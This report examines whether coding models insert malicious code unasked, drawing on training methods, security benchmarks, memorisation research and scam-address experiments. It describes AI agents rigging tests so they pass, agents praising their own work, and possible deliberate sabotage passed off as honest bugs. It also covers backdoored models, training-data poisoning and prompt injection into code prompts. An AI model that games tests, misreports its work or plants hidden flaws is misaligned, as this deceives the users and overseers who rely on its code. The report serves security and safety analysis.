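# Whether language models would insert malicious code, unasked, while writing large amounts of routine software

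## The question, and how a language model comes to write code

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write computer programs as well as prose. Programmers now give them much of their routine work, such as writing forms, tests, configuration files, and data-access code, which moves records in and out of a database. Suppose a company asks a model for several thousand lines of data-access code. The code runs and passes its tests. Weeks later, an engineer notices that one function, after checking a user's password, sends a copy to a server outside the company.

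That function is malicious code, because its purpose is to harm the user or a third party; code with a flaw that an attacker could exploit is only vulnerable. An employee could have asked the model for the function, or added it by hand afterwards. A web page that the model consulted could have carried hidden instructions to write it. Or the model could have written it without being told to. It might have copied similar code from its training data, or reacted to a trigger word that changes its behaviour. Writing thousands of lines of repetitive code might have raised the chance of a bad line (drift). Training on unrelated bad examples might have made the model behave worse in general, or it might have broken a rule to finish the job. Whether a model would do this unprompted, and how often, depends on how it learned to write code and on how people run it.

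### How a model learns to write code

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, developers run the model over a vast body of existing text, including code. At each position, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the code or explains its purpose. If thousands of files open a database connection, run a query and close the connection, the model comes to predict the closing line after the query. Training works the same way on everything else in the files, including harmful code.

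Most of that code comes from public repositories such as GitHub, where anyone can store a project. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, give the example of The Stack, a public dataset whose first version holds six terabytes of source code in 358 programming languages. They add that model developers often disclose little about their training data.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a fuller account than most of how a coding model was trained. The team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, took an existing general model and trained it further on trillions of tokens, mainly GitHub code in 370 languages, records of proposed changes to projects, and web pages. Roughly 600 billion of those tokens came as whole repositories, so that the model could learn how one file depends on another. The team also cut passages out of files and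 had the model fill the gaps, which is closer to editing than writing from top to bottom is. It masked highly repetitive passages, such as file headers and configuration blocks, because training repeatedly on near-identical text wastes effort and can make a model repeat itself.

After pretraining, a model responds to a request by continuing the text. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning to train it to answer requests, using a smaller set of examples that each pair a request with a good response. The Qwen Team's set included step-by-step records of completed programming tasks, which the team checked by running them, and answers that it filtered for correct function and security. A second model simulated a user and tried out the proposed code, which helped the team remove answers that did not work.

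Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can run the answer against unit tests, which are short programs that call a function and check what it returns. It is difficult to find enough tasks. One of the Qwen Team's solutions was to put bugs into working projects on purpose. The team kept a bug only if it made the existing tests fail and removing it made them pass again, which produced about 800,000 tasks. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes a similar system, in which the model's change must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before.

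*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training methods, calls fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning of this kind the dominant approach to building code agents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training after the initial phase accounts for a growing share of progress in AI systems. What the tests measure therefore matters. The password function in the opening example would satisfy both halves of the KwaiKAT check unless one of the tests monitored network traffic. The Qwen Team included tasks that called for secure code and scored them on both security and function, but these scores cover only what someone thought to check.

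Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that this is possible because the score is a proxy. For example, passing unit tests is treated as a sign that code works, but a model can pass a test by writing the expected answer directly into the program.

### How a model runs

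After training, the model still produces only probabilities for the next token. Other software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This software can pick the most probable token every time, which programmers call greedy decoding. More often it samples, which means it picks at random but favors more probable tokens. With sampling, the same request can produce different code each time.

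The chance of any particular passage is the product of the chances of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(x₁, …, x_T | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here c is the text the model starts from and the x's are the tokens it produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the password function needs four unusual steps, and that the rest of the code follows naturally once the model has taken them. If each step has a chance of one in a thousand, the whole function has a chance of one in a trillion. If something in the situation raises the chance of each step to one in ten, the function appears once in ten thousand attempts. That a model gives some probability to almost any text is therefore weak grounds for alarm, and many services cut off the least likely tokens anyway. The risk depends far more on what could make all the unusual steps more likely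 together.

A model's context is the text it works from when it produces the next token. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the term to cover the user's request as well as standing instructions, descriptions of tools, outside data and the history of the exchange. The model's own output also becomes part of the context as it writes. Context size is limited; Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, was trained with contexts of up to 262,144 tokens, or about 26,000 lines of code at ten tokens a line.

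A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model outputs a request to open a file or run the tests, ordinary software carries it out, the result is added to the context, and the model chooses the next step. Large jobs outgrow the context, and Anthropic describes several ways to handle this. In compaction, the model summarises the session so far and continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also keeps the five most recently opened files. An agent can also write notes to a file and read them back later, or a lead agent can give parts of the work to sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts with a clean context and may read tens of thousands of tokens, then return a summary of one or two thousand.

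An Anthropic engineer who built complete applications in this way has described how the division of labour between agents changed as models improved. In an early version, one agent turned the specification into a list of tasks, and another worked through the list one feature at a time, in fresh sessions linked by handoff files. A later version had a planner, a generator that wrote the code, and a separate evaluator that clicked through the running program as a user would. The evaluator was separate because agents tended to praise their own work. In one trial, the planner expanded a one-sentence request for a tool for making retro video games into sixteen features over ten rounds of work. With newer models, the engineer could run the whole build in one session, with automatic summaries along the way.

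A model therefore seldom writes several thousand lines of data-access code in one continuous pass. It may write them in dozens of separate stretches, each with a somewhat different context. In a later stretch, the model can read a bad function from an earlier one as part of the existing code base and imitate it.

### What counts as spontaneous

In this report, malicious code is "spontaneous" if the user didn't ask for it and nothing the model read during the job contained instructions to write it.

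The simplest explanation for malicious code from a language model is that a user asked for it, though the user may hide the purpose of the request. In the week after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the computer scientist Benjamin Tan told CyberScoop (*ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware*) that he had bypassed its safeguards by requesting software in pieces that were harmless until he combined them. The model was not given the whole program, but a person had still asked for every part of it.

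Instructions can also come from something the model reads during the job, such as a web page, a file or a package's documentation. In what security researchers call indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material that the model will retrieve, and the legitimate user never sees them. The text can be short. *MaPPing Your Model* (2024) describes an attack that adds less than 500 bytes to a programming prompt to try to make the model write vulnerabilities into code that otherwise works.

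Somebody may instead have tampered with the tool. Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, quotes a person who spent a weekend training BadSeek, a version of an openly available model, to put backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in some of the code it wrote. A company that installed such a model would get malicious code without asking for it, but the model would be doing what its maker built it to do.

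Finally, a person may have changed the model's output. Anyone with access to the repository can add a function after the model has finished, and the change history may still list the model as the author of the whole file.

All four can produce the same function, so an investigator cannot tell from the code alone which one happened. The investigator also needs the user's prompts, a log of everything the model read, proof that the model and its surrounding software are the versions the developer released, and the raw output to compare with the file in the repository. Without those records, blaming the model is a guess. Agents that write notes to themselves complicate the question. If a harmful idea in the notes began with the model, the case is still spontaneous, but if the model copied it there from a poisoned web page, the case is prompt injection that reached the code through the notes.

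Poisoned training data is a borderline case. Ji and colleagues describe data poisoning as an attacker contaminating the training data to produce a chosen behaviour, such as importing a malicious package more often. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the company that uses it. Publishing files where developers are likely to collect them may be enough, since models learn from a finite number of repositories that nobody has cleaned. As with BadSeek, someone clearly acted with intent. But the developer trained the model in good faith, and the user made an ordinary request that didn't call for harm. The definition depends only on the job, so poisoned output counts as spontaneous. It still needs separate treatment because, unlike an accident, poisoning lets an attacker choose the target and the timing. If the attacker also plants a trigger word in a file the model will read, the case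 is closer to prompt injection, though a trigger alone is not an instruction.

### The worry as an argument

The reasons for concern fit into four premises:

1. The model has learned to produce malicious code.
2. Something in routine work can bring that code out.
3. Very large output makes even rare events likely.
4. Review will miss some of them.

If all four hold, some malicious code that nobody requested will end up in working software. The four need different kinds of evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

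The direct way to test whether a model can write malicious code is to ask it to. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a security researcher at New York University, did so within days of ChatGPT's release. He gave it a beginner's exercise, a program with a memory flaw. CyberScoop reported that its attack code failed only because of a wrong character count, which it corrected when he prompted it to look again. Dolan-Gavitt also pointed out that legitimate software does nearly everything malware does. A proper login routine, for example, sends a password to a server, and the function in the opening example differs mainly in the address it sends the password to. A model therefore can't easily become good at ordinary programming without also learning the components of malicious code. Most professional programmers could write malicious code too, so the ability alone is weak evidence that a model would insert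 it unasked.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The best evidence for it would be an experiment that gives a model ordinary programming jobs, changes one thing (the training data, a word in the request, the length of the output, the difficulty of the task) and compares the rate of malicious code with that of an unchanged control. Many experiments instead cause the behavior deliberately, by training a model on bad examples or planting a trigger. These can show that malicious code can arise in this way, but evidence of how often it does so in normal use has to come from models that nobody has tampered with or from the record of deployed systems.

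For the third premise there is arithmetic. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, take a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. On average it will produce one a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63 percent. Real queries differ in their risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore write the chance of at least one bad output in n queries as

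1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

where each p is the chance for one query. They note that the few queries with the highest values often supply much of the total.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can prove. If a model completes 1,000 representative jobs without one malicious line, we can rule out only rates above roughly 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At a million jobs a day, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 bad results daily. Evidence about rarer behavior therefore comes from studies that ask a model the same thing thousands of times, or that estimate small probabilities from fewer attempts. Both kinds of study mostly used requests for something harmful, so we can apply their methods, but not their rates, to routine code. Even a large volume of jobs produces few cases if the rate is low enough. If the chance per job is one in a trillion, a million jobs a day would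 produce one case in about 2,700 years.

Evidence about review comes from a different kind of study. Researchers can put known bad functions into code and count how many the reviewers or scanning programs catch, or they can watch how programmers treat code from a model. Ji and colleagues use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust a machine's output and check it less carefully. Results on ordinary flaws may not transfer to malicious code, since a call to an unfamiliar server can be easier to notice than a missing length check. Missed code also affects the evidence for the second premise, because a function that nobody notices is never recorded as an incident.

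## Malicious code, vulnerable code and honest mistakes

Suppose the engineer who found the password function also finds a search page that lets any visitor read the whole customer database. Either could expose the customers' data, but the password function is malicious, while the search page is a kind of mistake that models often make. Anyone counting cases of malicious code has to distinguish the two. Three criteria help: what the code does, whom it benefits, and whether there is any attempt to hide it.

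### Function, benefit and concealment

The password function does harm every time it runs as written, while the search page works properly for ordinary visitors and does harm only when an attacker misuses it. A backdoor also does harm only when someone uses it, so the difference can't lie only in when the harm happens. But a backdoor's lines do nothing else, and the program would still do everything the company asked for without them. In the search page, the faulty line also performs the search.

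Anyone who finds the flaw in the search page can exploit it. The password function sends copies of passwords to one address, and a backdoor works only for people who know the secret. It is hard to give one particular outsider an advantage by accident. But some malicious code, such as a routine that wipes a company's disks, may benefit nobody.

Concealment can be a misleading function name, a scrambled web address, or a summary of changes that omits the function. It proves little by itself, because companies scramble legitimate code to stop competitors from copying it, while ransomware locks a victim's files and openly demands payment. Whether code is malicious therefore depends on what it does. If that can be interpreted in two ways, it helps to consider who benefits and whether anything was concealed.

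### What can stand in for intent

With a human programmer, we would also ask what the person meant to do, and an investigator could look for messages, a payment or a grudge. A model isn't paid, and it isn't clear that a system that assigns probabilities to tokens can mean to do anything. A model might write the password function only because its training data contained nearly identical files, and the code would do the same damage as if the model had planned it. Calling code malicious therefore doesn't settle what, if anything, the model was trying to do.

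Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and coding agents leave a log of each step. These records can partly make up for not knowing a model's intent. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, describes such a log from a test by the security company Endor Labs. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 had to restore a feature of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. An old version of the feature had let anyone on the network read the error log. Before editing anything, the agent wrote that the simplest way to serve the file would bypass the login check. It then produced a version that required a login. If it had written the same note and then produced a version that skipped the login check, ignorance would not explain the flaw.

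A model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its code, and a log with no bad plan in it doesn't rule one out. Researchers can instead measure whether the model's behaviour varies with the target, which doesn't require trusting its account of itself. An honest mistake should be about as likely for a hospital in one country as for a hospital in another. It should also be about as likely whether or not the model is told that an expert will check the result, unless being told this makes the model more careful.

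### Six hard cases

The search page probably has an SQL injection flaw. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type text that the database will run as a command. The faulty line does a job the user asked for, anyone can exploit it, and it is in plain view, so the code counts as vulnerable.

Programmers testing a page often add a line that skips the login. If the line stays in the finished product, it works exactly like a backdoor, so only the circumstances can show whether it was left in deliberately. A setting called "skip login for testing" that the agent used in its own tests and mentioned in its summary is a leftover. A bypass that needs a secret phrase, which the agent never used or mentioned, looks much more like a backdoor. Without the agent's log, the two may be impossible to tell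 apart.

A hard-coded key is a password or access key written directly into the code, where anyone who can read the code can find it. Models pick up this habit easily. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) asked GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool, to check whether a website's user was a moderator. Half of the 22 programs it produced contained hard-coded credentials. When the file already loaded its database password from a separate setting, only one in 22 did. A hard-coded key makes the code vulnerable. But if the key belongs to an outsider and the program accepts it as proof of identity, the code lets that outsider in and is malicious. Ownership matters in the same way when a model copies a scammer's web address into a program. If the model instead names a software package that doesn't exist, nobody owns the name until an attacker registers it.

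**Unrequested telemetry.** Telemetry is code that reports how people use a program. Counting crashes and sending the total to the company's own server is harmless, even if nobody asked for it, but sending the contents of every form to an unknown address is theft. Many ordinary products fall between these cases because they send usage figures to their makers by default. The type of data and the recipient matter most, followed by whether the documentation mentions the telemetry.

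An agent that can't fix a bug may change the test so that it always passes. This deceives the user and hides the failure, but it is reward hacking rather than malicious code, because its function is to get a passing result and it gives outsiders nothing. The code is still bad, and the test falsely reports that it works. It would be malicious if the agent rigged a security check to let a harmful function through.

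A dropper is a program that installs other malware. One hidden in a working bug fix is malicious on all three criteria, even if the fix is excellent. An agent might add a dropper only as a step towards finishing its task, but that motive would not change the classification of the code.

### How often models write vulnerable code

Pearce and colleagues made the first large measurement soon after Copilot's release. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where an obvious continuation could introduce a known type of flaw, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. Most of the flaws came from a "top 25" list published by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. About 40 percent of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. The researchers checked each program only for the flaw it was designed to test, and they didn't check whether the programs worked.

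Three years later, Ji and colleagues gave five models the same set of prompts, again chosen because they were likely to bring out bugs, and found bugs in almost half of the snippets. They also cite a study by Fu and colleagues of 452 Copilot snippets from real public projects, which is closer to ordinary use. In that study, 32.8 percent of the Python snippets and 24.5 percent of the JavaScript snippets had known weaknesses.

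Those studies dealt with short pieces of code, while *BAXBENCH* (2025) tested whole server applications. It combined 28 application descriptions with common programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. Its tests attacked the finished programs as an intruder would, and succeeded against about half of those that worked correctly. The best of the eleven models produced a correct and secure program in 35 percent of attempts.

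For changes to existing software, the most informative design is SusVibes, a benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched the histories of public Python projects for changes that had repaired a security flaw. They went back to the version before the repair, deleted the flawed feature, and asked a coding agent to write it again. The request described the feature without mentioning the old flaw, though the agents did get a general reminder about security. Functional tests then checked whether the feature worked, and security tests checked whether the old flaw had returned. The 186 tasks cover 79 types of weakness, and the projects average 236,000 lines.

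SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, did best with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. It produced working code for 57 percent of the tasks, but 79 percent of those solutions failed the security tests, so its code was both working and secure for 11.8 percent of the tasks. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also put agents in situations where human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Their best agent wrote correct and secure code for 23.8 percent of the tasks.

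Newer models do better. Endor Labs runs its own version of SusVibes, with 200 tasks, and removes solutions that a model evidently remembered from training. In spring 2026, the best score in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By September, Compagna reported 37.4 percent for Fable 5.1. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reported 34.1 percent for OpenAI's newest model and 36.9 percent, rather than 37.4, for Fable 5.1.

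| Agent program and model | Source | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that failed on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | Zhao and colleagues, December 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs, April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Compagna, September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | Compagna, September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

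The top row isn't strictly comparable with the others. When Endor Labs ran SWE-agent with the same Claude model on its own version of the benchmark, the secure score was 7.8 percent. Endor Labs also has a commercial interest in low scores because it sells a security product for coding agents. Its figures nevertheless show a large improvement within 2026. As in the academic work, the best agents still reproduce the old flaw in more than half of their working solutions to these tasks.

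### Why a high rate is weak evidence of malice

These percentages can't be taken as rates for routine code, because every SusVibes task is one where a human developer had already written vulnerable code. The original programmers would score zero on security, so an agent that fails 79 percent of these tasks may be no worse than the people who wrote the projects. Most forms, tests and configuration files also offer fewer chances to make a security mistake.

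The flaws look like oversights. Zhao and colleagues describe one in Django, a widely used framework for building websites, where the agent had to write the function that checks a user's password. Some accounts have no usable password, and the safe version performs a slow dummy check for them so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately for these accounts, so an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies. The flaw is real, but anyone could exploit it, and it has an innocent explanation, which is that the function returned early because there was no password to check.

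The surrounding code also affects whether a model writes vulnerable code, as we would expect if the model were imitating it. Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot a single SQL task and varied the rest of the file. None of its 18 completions was vulnerable when the file already contained a secure database function, but 17 of 18 were when that function was insecure. Careless code tends to appear near other careless code in training data, so a model can produce flaws by continuing that pattern, without any intent to do so.

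Zhao and colleagues tried to help Claude 4 Sonnet avoid security flaws. In one trial they told it which type of weakness each task involved, and the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent. In another, the agent first had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list. That share was then 14.5 percent, but the share of solutions that worked at all fell from 57 to 50 percent. The agent's choices covered 67 percent of the relevant weaknesses in tasks it then solved securely, and 56 percent in those it solved insecurely. These results are consistent with a model that often fails to notice security risks and sometimes breaks the feature when it tries to be careful. Deliberate sabotage could produce the same figures, but it isn't needed to explain them.

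### Sabotage that passes for a bug

A deliberate flaw can also pass for an honest mistake, especially if more than half of an agent's working solutions to security-sensitive tasks contain a flaw anyway. Programmers have shown how convincing such a disguise can be in the Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write innocent-looking C code that secretly does something harmful, such as miscounting votes. The 2015 rules gave extra points for bugs "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error".

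One earlier winner, a 55-line program by John Meacham, illustrates the idea. The task was to black out part of an image. Meacham chose a file format that stores each point of the image as a written number, with larger numbers for brighter points. His program replaced every digit in the blacked-out part with a zero, so a bright point stored as 234 became 000 and a dark one stored as 7 became 0. That part looked black, but the number of zeros still showed roughly how bright each point had been.

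The 2015 task, on nuclear disarmament, was to write a program that compares a warhead's radiation scan with a reference scan and answers yes or no, while secretly letting a country pass off a fake. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016) describes more than 40 entries. In one, a single missing letter turned a check for infinite values into a sine calculation. In the winning entry, by Linus Åkesson, one file stored each measurement in eight bytes and another read the same memory four bytes at a time. The comparison therefore covered only half of the scan and shrank the differences between large and small readings, so a warhead with most of its nuclear material removed could pass. The rest of the program, about 60 lines, was a standard comparison.

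Åkesson's program is malicious by the three criteria because it helps the cheating country and hides how it does so. But a reviewer who finds the mismatch sees only a common type of mistake. The contest didn't measure how often such code gets past a working review team, and skilled people with months to prepare wrote the entries. It shows, however, that a reviewer can read a single program carefully, find the bug, and still be unable to tell whether it is sabotage or an error.

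### Comparing matched tasks

Comparing many programs can reveal a pattern of flaws that a single program can't. A researcher gives a model many pairs of jobs that are identical except for the client, then counts the flaws in the code written for each client. Honest mistakes may be frequent, but they should be about as common for one client as for the other. If the model writes worse code for one of them, something about that client is affecting the result.

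In a hypothetical example, a model writes the same 400 programs for client A and client B, with the same agent program, instructions and security tests.

| Result for the pair (invented) | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flaw in both programs | 130 |
| Flaw in neither | 170 |
| Flaw only in A's program | 30 |
| Flaw only in B's program | 70 |

Client A received 160 flawed programs (40 percent) and client B 200 (50 percent). The 300 pairs with the same result on both sides provide no evidence about favouritism. In the other 100, the flaw would be equally likely to fall on either side if the client made no difference. It fell on client B's side in 70 of them, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. If the researcher ignored the pairing and compared 40 percent with 50, the figure would be about once in 200. Matching makes the test more sensitive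 because it removes the effect of differences in task difficulty.

A significant gap still wouldn't prove sabotage. Pearce and colleagues changed only the author's name at the top of a file. With no name, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. With the name of Andrey Petrov, who wrote a very popular Python library, 4 of 25 were, and with Pearce's own name, 11 of 24. The researchers had expected Petrov's name to help, because many people have probably checked his code for mistakes. A gap as wide as the one between the two names would occur by chance about three times in a hundred, so finding one among 16 variations of the prompt is not surprising. But if the effect is real, it would come from the code that appears with each name in the training data. Client names could have the same effect. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, reportedly writes flawed code more often when certain words appear in a request,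 and that too could come from either sabotage or associations in the training data.

A researcher can narrow down the explanations by deciding on the comparison in advance and using many clients of each kind, including invented ones that don't appear in the training data. The severity of the flaws also matters, because a model could give both clients the same number of bugs but put the serious ones only in B's code. The agent program has to stay the same too. In Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*, the model had a secure score of 29 percent under the agent program Cursor, compared with 19.6 percent under Claude Code in Compagna's figures. That gap is as large as the one in the invented example, although the client did not change.

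Rare sabotage is much harder to find this way. If it raised B's flaw rate by a tenth of a percentage point, and the two programs still differed in a quarter of the pairs, a researcher would need about two million pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Outright malicious code, such as the password function, is easier to count because honest mistakes almost never look like it. A few thousand jobs would probably be enough to detect a rate of one in a thousand. Direct counting also works when every client is equally at risk, as they would be if a model copied malicious code from its training data. Matched tasks would show no difference in that case.

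## Malicious code in ordinary training data, and when models reproduce it

A model can copy malicious code only if its training data contain some. The most precise public count comes from *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which describes a family of openly available coding models and their dataset. Before training, the team ran the antivirus program ClamAV over the source code, proposed changes, notebooks and discussion threads, and removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or about one in 11,000.

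The true share is probably higher. ClamAV mainly recognises malware by signatures, which are patterns from previously analysed samples, so it can miss new or rewritten malware. The team also left out the signatures most prone to false alarms. It didn't scan documentation, scientific papers or answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, all of which can contain exploits (programs that take advantage of a known flaw).

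Other researchers have counted whole projects. *SourceFinder* (2020) found 7,504 GitHub repositories that appeared to hold malware source code, using a method that was right about 89 percent of the time. *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (2024) compares that number with more than 28 million public repositories. After allowing for the errors, the proportion is roughly one in 4,000. Again, the search could find only malware that its method was able to identify.

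Much of the malicious code in training data is labeled. *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* examines repositories labeled as educational, including one with the full source code of a ransomware program, and reports that their number grows every year. A criminal can still use the code, but the label affects what a model learns. If file-encrypting code usually follows a description of ransomware, the model learns to predict it after such descriptions, which a request for a customer form doesn't contain.

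Other malware is disguised as ordinary software. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, studied the trade in stars, the marks of approval that users give to GitHub projects. One repository was presented as a blockchain application, but a hidden call in its code ran a script that stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake. Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, found 2,289 malicious versions of legitimate modules (reusable pieces of code) for the programming language Go. The attackers had copied each module and added scrambled code that downloads malware when a program imports the module. GitHub removed 684 repositories after the researchers reported them, but this doesn't delete any copies that a model developer has already collected.

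The StarCoder 2 team's deduplication would also have removed some of these copies. It grouped nearly identical files and kept one from each group, favouring files from repositories with more stars. This would normally keep a popular original over a malicious copy, though an attacker who bought stars for the copy could reverse the result.

### What makes a model reproduce its training data

Models never reproduce most of their training passages word for word. To test for memorisation, researchers usually give a model the opening of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the original text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that this happened more often with larger models, passages that occurred more times in the data, and longer openings. Each relationship was log-linear, which means that every tenfold increase in that factor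 raised the rate of reproduction by about the same number of percentage points.

*Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports an increase of 19 percentage points for model size. It also describes a control that compared GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, with a GPT-2 model of the same size trained on different data. GPT-Neo reproduced 40 percent of the test passages, while GPT-2 reproduced 6 percent. A model can complete some very predictable text without having seen it, but most of GPT-Neo's score depended on memorization.

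Repetition in the training data makes memorisation much more likely. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), another survey, reports that models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on data with the duplicates removed, and that models seldom memorised passages that occurred only a few times. But the 2023 survey notes that a few copies are sometimes enough, and when *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* repeated its analysis on other models, the effect of duplication was less regular than the effect of model size.

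Code models behave in much the same way. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) found a strong correlation between how often a piece of code occurs in the training data and how often the model outputs it. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) found that larger models memorise more, though code models memorise less than models of ordinary language. The models reproduced dictionaries, which are lists of names and fixed values inside a program, more readily than regular code. That is a little worrying, since an attacker's web address is also a fixed value.

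These tests may understate the problem because many of them use greedy decoding, which gives each passage only one chance to appear. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) sampled repeatedly instead. In one comparison, the share of passages that appeared at least once rose from 1.3 percent with greedy decoding to a maximum of 9.04 percent with repeated sampling. Repeated sampling is closer to real use, where millions of programmers send similar requests.

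A model is unlikely to reproduce a malware file that occurs only once in its training data. It is much more likely to reproduce a short passage that attackers have pasted into hundreds of repositories. Removing near-identical files may not remove that passage, because the files containing it can otherwise differ. But the usual test for such copying prompts the model with the passage's real opening. A company asking for data-access code would instead prompt it with the company's own code, which is unlikely to match the start of a credential stealer.

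### How far a routine context lowers the chance

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the opening matters. Let M mean that the next passage is malware and c the context before it:

P(M | c) = P(c | M) P(M) / [P(c | M) P(M) + P(c | not M) P(not M)]

Suppose that one file in 10,000 is malware, which is close to the share in the StarCoder 2 scan, and that a routine context, such as a half-written customer form, is 1,000 times rarer before malware than before ordinary code. The second number is invented. This context would then lower the chance of malware from one in 10,000 to about one in ten million. The chance would be very different in other contexts.

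| How common the context is before malware, compared with ordinary code (invented) | Chance that malware follows |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times rarer | about 1 in 10 million |
| Equally common | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 times more common | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 times more common | about 1 in 11 |

The calculation assumes a model that imitates its training data perfectly. Fine-tuning on good answers should lower the chance further, but the size of that effect would have to be measured. At a rate of one in ten million, a service that handled ten million such contexts a day would still produce about one case a day. The example shows that we can learn little from the total amount of malware in the data until we know what surrounds it.

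Disguised malware is the main difficulty for this argument. In the Go modules, the code before the malicious addition is the same as in the legitimate version, so the context does almost nothing to make the addition less likely. When a model reproduces such a module, the chance that it includes the addition depends on what share of the copies in its training data were malicious. Signs of a malicious author in the context would also make malicious code more likely, which is one explanation for why some models turn malicious after narrow training.

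A second problem with the calculation is that it treats malware as a whole file of unusual code, when a single web address can make code malicious, as with the password function. If scammers have written most of the public text about some task, the address that best fits the request may belong to them.

### Scam addresses in generated code

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 after running a program that ChatGPT had written for him. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the conversation. He asked for a script to buy a particular token. ChatGPT first wrote one for the wrong blockchain, then a general script for the right one, Solana. Neither would have stolen his money. He then asked for the script to buy from a particular popular trading platform. The platform had no official interface for this, and ChatGPT wrote a program that sent his wallet's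 private key, the secret that controls all the money in it, to an outside address. The program failed several times, ChatGPT helped him fix it, and his wallet was empty within 30 minutes of the successful run.

The scammers had published documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and other sites. Its wording closely matched the trader's request. Both Chen and colleagues and a heise online news report from the time, *ChatGPT*, treat the theft as a case of a model absorbing a scam in training.

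The evidence suggests instead that ChatGPT found the scam address by searching the web. In an editor's note, CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* observes that the trader's screenshot shows a list of sources, which suggests a web search. The same article reports that the address was only two months old. Chen and colleagues give October 2023 as the end of the training data for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, so a model with that cutoff could hardly have memorised an address that the scammers registered almost a year later. If ChatGPT did find the address by searching, the harmful call came from a page it read during the job, so this was not spontaneous insertion but something closer to prompt injection.

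The theft is therefore a weak example, but the experiment that followed doesn't depend on it. Chen and colleagues tested models without search tools. They took about 307,000 addresses from two public lists of scam sites and found 28,570 pages that they could still read. They gave the visible text of each page to a language model and had it write programming requests meant to lead another model to that page. This produced 265,114 requests. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) then wrote just over a million programs from these requests.

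The researchers extracted every web address from the programs and submitted it to three commercial detection services. If any service flagged an address, they counted the program containing it as malicious. On average, 4.24 percent of the programs counted as malicious, with rates ranging from 3.19 to 5.94 percent depending on which models wrote the requests and the code. Sampling more randomly changed little. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it produced rates between 4.19 and 5.09 percent.

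The team built a harder set of requests for testing newer models, starting with the 3,150 for which all four models had produced a flagged address. Of these, 1,991 mentioned a known scam address. The team took a sample of 400 from that group and all 1,159 of the others, and three researchers checked by hand whether each was a normal request for code. The final benchmark has 1,377 requests, of which 1,035 mention no scam address. About half involve cryptocurrency, and the rest include online shops, travel and investment.

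| Model | Malicious, share of all requests | Malicious, share of completed programs | Requests blocked by a content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
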